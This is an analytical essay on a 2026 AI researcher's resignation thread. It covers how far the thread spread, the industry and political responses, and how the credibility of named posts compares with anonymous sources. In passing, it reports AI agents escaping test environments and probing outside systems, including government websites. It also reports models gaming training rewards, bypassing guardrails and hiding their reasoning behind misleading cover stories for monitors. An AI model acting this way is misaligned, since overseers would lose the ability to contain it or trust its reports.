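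Hubinger and Marks confirmed that developers fear extinction and have no reliable way to prevent it, but neither endorsed Coxon's accusation that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Hubinger's remark about the company trying its best suggests that he disagreed with it. Marks said he stays at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make the worst outcomes less likely. He and Coxon agreed on most of the facts but drew opposite conclusions about whether to keep working there.

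Hubinger's number also covers a longer period than Coxon's claim. Coxon wrote about the end of this decade, roughly 2030, while Hubinger wrote about the next ten years, to 2036. Several summaries merged the two, including the description at the top of paddo's article, which gives Hubinger's estimate as over 10% "this decade". The figure is one person's estimate, but not an unusual one. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI.

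Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to The Philadelphia Inquirer or the Associated Press. According to paddo, Anthropic then told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. On 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with ..."

### How long Coxon was at Anthropic, and what he gave up

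Coxon's first post was accurate but easy to misread. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, most of them at OpenAI, which he joined in 2023 and where he worked on GPT-4o and other projects. Fortune's headline for Huamani's Associated Press report described "3 years of working at the lab", meaning Anthropic.

Accounts of how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic conflict. He told Axios four months, as its *Scoop* reported, while critics said six weeks. paddo cites the Daily Caller, which reported that he started in July. That would mean he stayed ten weeks at most.

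The best-supported figure for Coxon's time at Anthropic is four months. He gave it on the record, and it matches what he said about his shares. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their equity vests, and he said he left two months short of that. If he had started in late July, he would have been more than four months short. The match adds only modest support because both statements come from Coxon, but there is less evidence for the critics' figure.

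Even four months is a short time to judge a company's culture. Coxon also worked on pretraining, not safety, so he was probably better placed to see how fast Anthropic was moving than how carefully it tested its models. His description of the company's reasoning would be fairly weak evidence on its own, but Marks, who runs a safety team there, said much the same.

When Coxon "gave up his equity", as Axios put it in its headline, he gave up shares that had not yet vested, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo had put at risk shares he had already earned. Coxon's sacrifice may still have been large. Nolan reported that Anthropic was aiming to list on the stock market as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and Coxon's first shares would have vested in early November. Axios did not say how many he would have received.

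Coxon told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." That answers the suspicion that warnings about powerful AI are really advertisements for it, and a column in Fortune (2026) gave him credit for it. But he kept his equity in OpenAI, one of the two companies he accused. His thread was at least as hard on OpenAI as on Anthropic, and a ban on improving models would presumably hurt both companies, so he does not seem to have been trying to help OpenAI by hurting its rival.

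Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead.

This is hard to reconcile with "neither company is acting responsibly", unless Coxon meant that taking part in the race is itself irresponsible, as his fourth and fifth posts suggest. But someone who saw only the first post could easily have concluded that he had watched Anthropic skip safety tests. Axios called him a whistleblower, a word that usually implies exposing wrongdoing, although the same article reported that he had seen no wrongdoing of this kind at Anthropic. His clarification appeared in an interview after the thread had spread.

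### What followed in September

Coxon's only direct appeal was to other researchers. The Fortune column criticized this for leaving the public with nothing to do. Without a request from him, people on social media told one another to call their legislators. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) asked whether he would have done more good by staying and pressing his concerns inside the company.

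Politicians responded within about two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sides with the Democrats, wrote that "the very people building this technology admit" the danger, and said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Democratic representative Lori Trahan said it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

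Azeem Azhar, an AI investor and researcher, also responded, writing that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, it had better include the risk of extinction in the prospectus for its share sale.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He also promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay without making similar promises.

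paddo compares the two texts and points out that Amodei and Coxon wanted different things. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had also objected to private companies making such decisions alone, but under Amodei's plan Anthropic would still set its own pace, with evaluators watching. Evaluators with embedded access might catch a company breaking its promise, which would be of some use, but they could not force the company to keep it.

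Four paying users of AI chatbots soon challenged the pledges in a proposed class action, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. If courts accept that argument, companies may find it risky to agree on a pace without government backing.

OpenAI went further anyway, pausing training of its most capable models on 25 September. Three days later it said it was holding back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety worries.

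Trump was less receptive. Earlier in the month he had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax", and on 19 September he promised that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, in which the companies agreed to set up internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

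Congress added nothing binding. Lau and colleagues note that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. This did not kill the bills, but it meant that neither would pass quickly while public attention was high.

Coxon also repeated his warning in testimony. An October CBS News report on a different dispute, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, included a video about the "Anthropic whistleblower" reaffirming his warning.

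### How much did the thread cause?

The colleagues' replies are the easiest effect to attribute to Coxon's post. Hubinger and Marks were answering him directly and probably would not have written their posts that night otherwise. Amodei also commented on Coxon by name to CNN.

The thread changed what politicians said that week more than what they were trying to do. Sanders had already proposed legislation against superintelligent models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Trahan had recently introduced a bill of her own. The thread is more likely to have influenced Cruz, since alarm from a Republican was more surprising. But his remark committed him to little, and Republican senators later blocked the two bills.

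Coxon's influence is hardest to judge in the case of Amodei's essay. It came four days after the thread and opened with two of the same concerns, self-improving AI and the Hugging Face attack. But Amodei had already signed the July letter, and OpenAI's chief scientist had called for a slowdown two days before Coxon posted. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the labs as being in "full panic" about public opinion even before Anthropic's insiders spoke up. Other chief executives were also ready to endorse the essay when it came out, and it was accompanied by a new commitment on evaluators, which suggests that some of the work predated the thread. Coxon may have affected the essay's timing or tone, and he certainly gave Amodei a larger audience.

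OpenAI's own security incidents are a more obvious explanation for its pause in training than the resignation of a pretraining researcher at a competitor. During September, the company disclosed that its agents had broken into or probed outside systems, including US and Australian government websites. The day after Coxon's thread, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident of a Claude model reaching outside systems. These disclosures also put pressure on the White House, as did the November elections, in which AI had become a central issue.

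On 9 September, the day after Coxon's thread, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The timing is not evidence that the thread led to the laws, because legislators must have passed the bills before Coxon posted.

Coxon did not claim much credit for the response. When WIRED asked why his statements had drawn wide attention when so many similar ones had not, he said it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the recent escapes from test environments. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from the same company seven months earlier led to nothing comparable, which supports Coxon's explanation. But Sharma's letter was vaguer, and no senior colleague publicly replied to it with a numerical estimate of the danger.

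If Coxon had left quietly, the companies would probably still have made some version of September's pledges, perhaps later and with less public argument. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence is the part least likely to have happened without Coxon's post.

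## Do direct posts reach more people than reported stories?

The most successful direct post probably reached more people than almost any single news article, but most direct posts reach far fewer people than that one did. Jacob Coxon's first post drew about 169 million views on X, Jan Leike's best-known post about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's letter about 1 million. News outlets rarely publish readership figures for individual articles, so nobody can compare the two routes fairly.

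### What a view count measures

X adds one to a post's view count each time the post appears on a logged-in user's screen. Someone who sees it on a computer and again on a phone counts twice, according to X's *About view counts*, and authors add to the total when they view their own posts. In its developer documentation, X warns that the figure is not the number of unique users.

A post can gain a view from a user who scrolls past without reading it, while a news site counts a visitor only when someone opens the article. Many visitors leave before finishing, so visits also overstate readership, though probably by less than views do. There is no standard rate for converting between views and visits.

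Journalists sometimes confuse views with people. Huamani wrote for the Associated Press that Coxon's posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", and Lichtenberg at one point wrote of "over 100 million accounts". PBS News Hour was more careful, describing a post "seen more than 70 million times". If the average viewer saw Coxon's post five times, 169 million views would mean about 34 million people. At ten times each, it would mean about 17 million, still an exceptional audience for one article.

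The count also excludes views by people who are not logged in and views of the post embedded in news articles. It therefore overstates how many people saw the post on X and leaves out everyone who saw it elsewhere.

### A few million views or 169 million

Coxon's post received about nine-tenths of its views in the first two days. It had more than 70 million by PBS News Hour the evening after he posted, and more than 150 million when Fortune checked on Thursday afternoon, less than two days after the post. paddo recorded 169 million on Sunday, and *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) showed the same figure on Tuesday.

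Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts that other AI researchers wrote in response, along with their view counts. The table lists some of these posts alongside the resignations.

| Post | Views | When counted | Coxon's first post had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, first post | 169 million | After five to seven days | |
| Evan Hubinger (Anthropic), reply to Coxon | 42.3 million | After about a week | 4 times as many |
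| Leike, "shiny products" post | 6.1 million | Reported two years later | 28 times as many |
| Anna Wang (Anthropic), reply to Coxon | 2 million | After about a day | 84 times as many |
| Sharma, resignation letter | About 1 million | Within two days | 169 times as many |
| Jason Wolfe (OpenAI), reply to Hubinger | 0.5 million | After less than two days | 330 times as many |

Sharma's figure is the least reliable. Lichtenberg reports it as the total after 48 hours, but Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning*, citing Forbes, dates it to the afternoon of the day Sharma posted. His letter presumably gained more views later. If the count eventually tripled, Coxon's lead would fall from 169 times to about 56 times, which is still large.

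The three resignation posts averaged about 59 million views, but the median was 6.1 million. The median is a better guide for anyone deciding whether to post, though it is probably still too high, because these three posts became famous and nobody keeps a list of resignation posts that hardly anyone noticed.

The 169 million views are also only for the first of Coxon's seven posts. His third, which claimed that AI's developers believe it "could kill us all", had 24.1 million views around the time the first passed 150 million, or about a sixth as many. Hubinger's reply, which quoted the third post, had 40.2 million. X evidently does not add a view to a post each time someone sees it quoted, and many users must have first seen Coxon's most alarming claim alongside a senior colleague's endorsement.

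### Why did Coxon's post spread so much further?

paddo's explanation is that Coxon's colleagues confirmed what he had written. When Leike and Sharma resigned, no senior colleague publicly endorsed their warnings in this way. Hubinger replied to Coxon 83 minutes after the thread began, and by early the next morning his reply was part of the news. Stanciuc mentioned it in the summary at the top of her article.

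This is the clearest difference between the cases, but it cannot easily explain the whole gap. On 10 September, Coxon's first post had nearly four times as many views as Hubinger's reply. Even if every view of the reply had sent someone to the original, the reply would account for only about a quarter of the original's views. Hubinger also got much of his audience from Coxon, so the influence ran both ways. Hour-by-hour view counts would show whether the thread began to spread widely before or after the reply, but only X and perhaps Coxon have them.

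Same-day press coverage explains less of the difference in view counts among the three. *Fortune* covered Leike's thread the day he posted it, and *Forbes* reported on Sharma's letter within hours. Coxon had more coverage, starting with an exclusive in the *Wall Street Journal*, but the press could raise his view count only by sending people to X or by giving X's users something to discuss.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, and argues that an angry public was ready to believe the worst of AI companies. When Leike resigned in May 2024, organised opposition to data centres barely existed. Public opinion turned against them in polls in February and March 2026. By the time Coxon posted, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think it was good to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about rising electricity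 rates.

Sharma's letter doesn't fit this theory well, because he posted it just as opinion was turning, yet his reported count is much lower than Leike's from two years earlier. The comparison suggests that public anger is not enough by itself, but it does not refute Lichtenberg, since Sharma's letter was gentler and vaguer than either of the others and his count is an early one. People can also oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills without having any opinion about human extinction.

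Other surveys show a broader dislike of AI. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI among US adults. Ten days before Coxon resigned, The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) described a poll in which more than three in four young Americans did not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is closer to Coxon's subject. The share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Because the polls were three years apart, they cannot show whether liberals' concern grew before or after Coxon's thread.

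Coxon attributed his post's reach to timing, since it followed the summer's escapes from test environments. He also happened to post on a day when X was already full of AI news. Josh of Arc (2026) recalls in *What the Hell Happened This Week?* that word had spread there early that morning about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids flow.

Confirmation by colleagues and the summer's incidents seem to be the best explanations, with public hostility also contributing. But three posts are far too few to separate the causes, and luck may have mattered as much as any other factor. Researchers who study cascades have explained how a small early difference can grow very large.

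### How a cascade works

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the availability cascade, in which a belief spreads because people keep hearing it. It works roughly like this:

1. Someone states an alarming belief in public.
2. People who hear it can now call the danger to mind more easily, and people tend to think a danger is likelier when it comes to mind easily.
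3. Some of them repeat the belief, either because it has convinced them or because they would look foolish or callous if they disagreed.
4. The repetition brings the danger to mind for more people, some of whom repeat it in turn.

An information cascade can happen even when everyone reasons well, without any such quirk of memory. Suppose a warning starts out equally likely to be sound or unsound, and readers decide one at a time which it is. Each reader has a private hunch that is right two times out of three, and can see what earlier readers decided but not their hunches.

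The first reader follows their own hunch. If the second reader has the same hunch, there are now two public verdicts on the same side. A third reader with the opposite hunch has two pieces of evidence against one, and should go along with the first two. The third reader would have given the same verdict whatever their hunch, so the fourth reader learns nothing from that verdict. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone afterwards.

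The first two readers are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the next two readers start again. This assumes that a reader with evenly balanced evidence follows their own hunch. The crowd is therefore wrong with probability 1/9 ÷ (1/9 + 4/9), or one time in five, compared with one time in three for a single reader. But a thousand people who agree may have no more evidence between them than the two readers whose agreement the rest followed.

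Coxon's first post on X had about 164,000 reposts, but most of the people who shared it presumably knew nothing about Anthropic beyond what they had just read. Hubinger knew more about the company, so his single reply was better evidence of what AI developers believe than all those reposts together.

The replies from other lab staff are harder to weigh. Borrowing a term from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, paddo calls them a "preference cascade", in which people reveal opinions they had been hiding once they see others do it. Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's worry was "a common sentiment amongst my peers". She posted about 15 hours after Hubinger, when speaking up was probably less risky. Still, she was reporting what she had heard herself, so her reply added some evidence even if Hubinger's had encouraged her to post.

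Neither theory helps determine whether a claim is true. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience makes him neither more nor less credible than Sharma. A critic who dismisses the thread as a viral panic still needs to address its claims.

### Who saw the thread and who heard about it

Only a minority of Americans use X for news. In Pew Research Center surveys from 2024, about 12% of US adults said they regularly got news there. About a quarter at least sometimes got news from podcasts, a similar share from print publications, and about two-thirds from news websites or apps. These figures do not give an exact ranking because the one for X counts only regular use. The surveys also cover only the United States, while X's view counts include views from all over the world.

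A post with a small audience can still reach the people it was meant for. Coxon wanted to reach researchers at the labs, and judging by the replies, he did so within hours. A television report would have reached far more people who had no say in what the labs did next.

News organisations then took the story to people who did not use X. Many outlets republish reports from agencies such as the Associated Press. PBS ran the agency's story on Coxon as *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and KGO, a San Francisco television station, carried the news the same day. On Wednesday night Coxon explained his fears to Anderson Cooper on CNN. In Britain, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked about the chance of extinction in an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI.

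In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Brian Merchant (2026), a technology writer who does not believe AI will exterminate humanity, describes a week of questions about extinction from people who seldom talked about AI. This is only one writer's experience, but X's count cannot measure this kind of reach.

These audiences received an edited version of the warning. Coxon had written that "the people building AI" believed it could kill everyone, while the Associated Press reported that "some working on AI development" believed it could threaten human life. The AP's wording is more cautious and perhaps more accurate.

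Legislators heard the warning too, but the comments from Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders do not show whether they read the thread, saw it on television or heard about it from an aide. Congressional offices commonly circulate press clippings, so a newspaper story can reach a senator who never looks at X. There is little good evidence on what legislators themselves read about AI.

A post can also reach a senator without persuading him to act. Cruz was alarmed, but he called a pause "an impossible endeavor" because China would not join it. The writer Claire Berlinski, commenting on Josh of Arc's essay, dismissed the episode as "a minor social media brouhaha" that would have no effect in Congress. Politicians talked about it more than she expected, but Congress passed no binding AI rules that month.

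### Stories from anonymous sources

Stories that rely on anonymous sources have no comparable numbers. Axios does not appear to have published an audience figure for its report on employees' fears about unreleased models, nor Vox for its reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements. View counts are available for the outlets' own X posts linking to the stories, but they leave out people who read the stories on the outlet's site, in an email newsletter or in another publication's summary, who are probably most of the readers.

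A better method would be to ask a representative sample of people what they have heard about. In February, a poll for ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, asked 1,976 US adults how much they had heard about Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, and 56% said "not much" or "nothing at all". No pollster appears to have asked the same question about Coxon's thread or the Axios report, but the ITIF result is a reason to doubt that most Americans know about either.

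Even an accurate audience figure would be a poor measure of influence. The audience for Vox's stories was probably a small fraction of the size of Coxon's, but it included OpenAI's executives and former staff, and the company dropped its threat to take away vested equity the same month.

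## Is a named post more credible than anonymous sources in a news story?

A named post is usually better evidence than any single anonymous source because readers can look into its author. A few anonymous sources with independent knowledge can outweigh a named post, but readers of a news story can rarely tell whether two dozen sources provide two dozen independent pieces of evidence or only two.

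### What a name lets readers check

When someone signs a warning, readers can find out what job the person did, what they have said before and what they might gain. Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation, skeptics were arguing over how many months he had spent at Anthropic, and anyone could learn that he still held shares in OpenAI. These details helped readers decide how far to trust him, even though some of them hurt his case.

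A name also makes it easier for other people to correct the speaker. Coxon's colleagues could have objected if he had misdescribed what they believed, but several agreed with him. Colleagues of an anonymous source don't know who spoke, so they can't say whether that person was in a position to know. Readers can also judge a named speaker by past mistakes. If Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts turn out wrong, people will trust his next one less, but an anonymous source who gets something wrong loses only the reporter's trust.

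The comparison of motives is less one-sided. A named speaker may want fame, a new job or an audience, and an anonymous source can't easily get any of these from a news story. But an anonymous source may have a grudge or a large shareholding that only the reporter can ask about.

### When does a sacrifice make a warning believable?

People who defend named speakers often point to what those speakers gave up. Their argument relies on the idea of a costly signal, a statement that is more believable because it requires a sacrifice a liar would be less willing to make. In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence used similar reasoning to explain how a degree could impress employers even if the student had learned nothing useful. Employers can still infer ability from the degree as long as less able students find it harder to get.

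Suppose a researcher would forfeit $500,000 in shares by speaking out. Someone who sincerely feared a disaster and valued warning the public at $1 million would speak, while someone who wanted only attention and valued it at $200,000 would keep quiet. The public could then infer that a researcher who gave up the shares was sincere. But if the attention were worth $800,000, both people would speak, and the public could no longer use the sacrifice to tell them apart.

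Readers therefore need some idea of what an insincere person could have gained, as well as the size of the sacrifice. Kokotajlo's case is strong on this test because he risked most of his family's wealth when he had little public profile. Coxon gave up unvested shares and received enormous attention, although he could hardly have counted on it. Axios noted that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. Their warnings probably cost them less money, which makes the warnings weaker evidence of sincerity but is no reason to think the researchers were lying.

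Even if a researcher sacrifices a lot to give a warning, that is evidence of sincerity rather than accuracy. People have given up fortunes for beliefs that turned out to be false. A reader who is sure the researcher is sincere still has to ask how the researcher would know.

Anonymous sources may also take large risks, particularly if they still work at the lab. But anonymity is meant to make speaking less risky. The reporter can see whatever risk remains and consider it when deciding whom to believe, but readers cannot.

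### What the reporter can find out

A reporter who knows the sources' names can ask each of them the same question separately, compare the answers and follow up. Young, Courtney and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, tested the effect of this kind of exchange by asking investigators to assess simulated whistleblower reports. When the whistleblower only sent a message, investigators found anonymous whistleblowers less credible than identified ones. When the two could write back and forth, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

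A reporter can question a source, roughly as an investigator can, and usually knows the source's name, while a reader of the finished story gets a message from a stranger and cannot reply. The experiment suggests why a reporter may reasonably believe a source whom readers doubt, but it gives readers no direct reason to share that belief, so they have to trust the reporter.

That trust has sometimes been a mistake. In 2004 *USA Today* revealed that its foreign correspondent Jack Kelley had invented many of his unnamed sources. Duffy (2014) studied a century of journalism textbooks, trade coverage and codes of ethics, and found that the tradition of independently verifying what unnamed sources say had weakened. Poynter (2005) described a reader survey in which 44% said anonymity made them less likely to believe what they read, and readers cautioned that only the media's own credibility was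 at risk.

The reporter's other advantage is access to people who still work at the lab. Former employees know what the company was like until they left, but in a fast-moving field their knowledge may soon be out of date. Coxon resigned in September 2026 and would have had little first-hand knowledge of the models that Anthropic's staff were arguing about in November.

### What Axios reported in November 2026

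On 24 November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said staff were discussing whether to keep future models internal and whether to train new ones at all.

The article also gave technical reasons for the alarm. AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety guardrails. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this cheating. Sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

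Readers could check some of this against public information.

| Claim in the article | What readers could check |
|---|---|
| Unreleased models are far more powerful than public ones | An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old |
| The models are hard to contain in internal tests | Both companies had already disclosed escapes from test environments, but not the tests these sources described |
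| Models hide their reasoning from monitors | The article named no model or test and gave no rate |
| Many employees think the models are unsafe to release | Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly that development was becoming too fast to keep safe; readers could not tell how many people "many" meant |
| Executives have lost touch with the risks | Nothing directly |

Axios quoted only one source at length, identified as "one researcher", who said that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. Readers can't tell whether this person works at Anthropic, OpenAI or elsewhere, because Axios said it had spoken to sources inside and outside the two companies. The quotation is also a prediction that an outside academic could have made just as well.

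Trusting News, which advises newsrooms on their relations with readers, recommends that outlets explain why they granted anonymity and what they did to ensure accuracy. For a story like this one, it would help to know how many sources worked at each company and how many had seen the test results themselves. Too much detail could expose the sources, but even rough counts would be more informative than the total number of sources.

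An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly. Anthropic also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work.

In the replies Axios quoted, neither company denied that its internal models were much more powerful or that its staff were worried. Companies often avoid discussing unreleased products, so this only modestly supports the story. Still, both had commercial reasons to reject a false report that their next products might be unfit to sell. Anthropic's reply reads more like part of the internal debate than a denial that one was happening.

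### How much are two dozen sources worth?

Readers can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a piece of evidence should change their minds. They start with the odds that a claim is true and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

A reader gives even odds, or 1 to 1, to the claim that the newest model from Corvane, the invented lab, has escaped from its test environment. Then a former Corvane engineer makes the claim in a signed post. The reader thinks such a post is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds become 3 to 1, which is a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%.

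Now suppose the reader never saw the post, and instead reads a news story in which 24 anonymous employees make the same claim. The reader finds each of them less credible than the engineer, and gives each a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If the sources are independent, the reader can multiply all 24 ratios together to get about 17,000. The odds are then about 17,000 to 1, which is close to certainty.

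But perhaps only two of the employees saw any evidence, and the other 22 heard about it from them. The story then has two independent sources, so the odds are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. That is a probability of about 69%, lower than for the engineer's post.

| Independent anonymous sources | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
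| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 24 | About 17,000 to 1 | 99.99% |

The ratios of 3 and 1.5 are only illustrative, but with these numbers it takes just three independent sources to beat the named post.

Sources are independent here if their mistakes are unrelated. Two engineers who separately examine Corvane's logs might each misread them, but they are unlikely to make the same error. If one engineer examines the logs and tells 23 colleagues, a single misreading produces 24 false reports. The reporter could interview all 24 people carefully, find that their accounts match, and still be wrong.

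Even a small chance of a shared mistake limits what a large number of sources can prove. Suppose that if the claim were false, there would still be a 5% chance that a convincing rumour had persuaded all 24 sources. Their agreement is then at most 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, because no probability is higher than 100%. A reader who started at even odds should therefore go no higher than 20 to 1, or about 95%, even if the reporter adds more people who could have heard the same rumour.

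How independent Axios' sources were depends on the claim. Each employee is the best authority on their own fear, so when the claim is that employees are afraid, it doesn't matter much whether they influenced one another. Two dozen sources are strong evidence that the fear exists, but not that most staff share it, since worried people are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. For the claim that the models are nearly impossible to control, many of the sources may have relied on the same few test results. Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff presumably saw different tests, so at least two sources were probably independent, but readers have no good way to tell how many more were.

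The same problem affects the public replies to Coxon. His colleagues at Anthropic had read many of the same papers and heard many of the same arguments, so their agreement on the danger is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Bryan Cantrill, a computer engineer who rejects the extinction warnings, makes a similar point in *The contagion of fear* (2026). He thinks Coxon probably got his fears from other people, and complains that "the sheer number of frightened experts becomes its own kind of evidence". Cantrill is right to discount the number, but shared fears can still be correct, because people also agree when they have all read the same accurate report.

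Many readers don't discount repeated reports that share a source. In experiments with invented news articles, people have tended to be about as confident in a claim when several articles traced back to one original source as when each article had its own. They distinguished the two cases better when the claim was about something a person could witness. That is little help with AI risk, where most of the disagreement is about how to interpret what people have seen.

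### Do unnamed sources make readers less likely to believe a story?

In a survey of 10,300 US adults reported in Pew Research Center's *Most Americans see a place for anonymous sources in news stories* (2020), 67% said it was acceptable for journalists to use anonymous sources only in special cases. Another 15% said it was always acceptable, and 18% said it never was. Among Republicans, 29% said never, compared with 8% of Democrats.

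Pew also found that 68% thought an anonymous source had at least some influence on whether they found a story credible. Pew did not ask in which direction, though presumably most people meant that it made them more doubtful. People may be wrong about what influences them, which is why experiments are useful. In a typical one, researchers give some readers a story with named sources and others the same story without the names, then compare their credibility ratings.

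Several such studies found that anonymous sources make stories less credible to readers. Pjesivac and Rui (2014) ran an experiment with 620 people in the United States and China, chosen for their different journalistic standards. Participants in both countries rated stories with only anonymous sources as less credible than stories with identified ones. Sternadori and Thorson (2009) reached a similar conclusion in *Anonymous Sources Harm Credibility of All Stories*. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Anonymity and believability* notes that their result confirmed studies from the late 1970s and early 1990s.

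Other researchers found less of an effect. In *Impact Of Unnamed Sources On Credibility Not Certain*, Smith (2007) found that readers gave similar ratings to a whistle-blowing story, the kind most relevant here, whether or not it named its source. According to Duffy's summary of the study, unnamed sources did lower ratings for stories that made allegations about someone personally. If Smith is right, readers might accept anonymous employees' account of a dangerous model but be warier of their complaint that executives are out of touch.

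Duncan, Culver and colleagues varied three things in a political story: whether it named the source, whether it quoted the source directly, and the source's political connection to the subject. Each had little or no effect by itself, but together they changed how credible people found the story. Leaving out a name therefore probably lowers credibility by an amount that varies and is sometimes close to zero. A reporter's other choices can make the effect larger or smaller.

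People also discount what they read on social media, which counts against the direct post. *A Platform Penalty for News?* (Agadjanian, Cruger and colleagues, 2022) found a small loss of credibility when people saw information on Facebook. The Brechner Center's *Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,210 US residents read news stories that cited public records, academic experts, social media or no source. Stories that cited records did best, and those that cited social media did no better than those that cited no source. The stories were about bridges, food recalls and water quality, and an AI researcher's signed thread may be more persuasive than social media in general. Still, the result gives a departing employee a reason to support a warning with documents if they can do so lawfully.

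The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two routes is a study of reports about corrupt politicians. In *Media Credibility and Voter Penalization of Corrupt Politicians in Latin America*, Van Klaveren, Murshed and Papyrakis (2024) told people in ten cities about a report of corruption and randomly varied where it was said to have appeared. People found reports on social media less credible than those from newspapers or state auditors, and anonymity lowered credibility further. Anonymous posts also made people less willing to punish the politician when voting.

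This suggests that a newspaper has an advantage over a named individual on social media, and that an anonymous post is the worst choice. However, the people posting were journalists, and the researchers did not test a newspaper story with unnamed sources. None of these experiments compares a named insider's post with a reported story that relies on anonymous insiders, so they cannot show which the public would believe more.

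The answer may also differ between readers. In preliminary results from *Examining Audience Trust of Official Source and Whistleblower Information Disclosure*, self-identified conservatives trusted whistleblowers more than official sources, while liberals trusted official sources more. *Same Scandal, Different Standards* (2021), an experiment with 591 people, found that the details readers wanted journalists to reveal about a whistleblower scandal depended on the readers' ideology, who published the story and whom it accused. These judgements could change when editors were open about their decisions.

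### Are warnings from named staff just advertising?

Critics of named speakers often argue that talk of extinction sells AI. Hamiel (2026) argues in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* that an AI that could wipe out humanity must be powerful, and investors pay for power. He thinks competition forces every lab to give such warnings, because if Sam Altman warned of extinction and Dario Amodei did not, OpenAI would seem to have the better models. As evidence, he points out that AI companies did not try to silence Coxon or offer a different account.

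The argument that these warnings are marketing has some force against chief executives, who profit when investors are impressed, but it is much weaker against people who have left. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares, and he raised the possibility of a ban on improving models, which a company would be unlikely to advertise. Jan Leike's complaint that safety had lost out to "shiny products" was not promotional either.

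The companies' failure to silence Coxon is weak evidence too. OpenAI was badly embarrassed in 2024 over contract terms that discouraged former staff from criticising it, so any lab had reason to leave him alone even if it strongly objected to what he wrote. His colleagues' agreement is also to be expected if they believed him.

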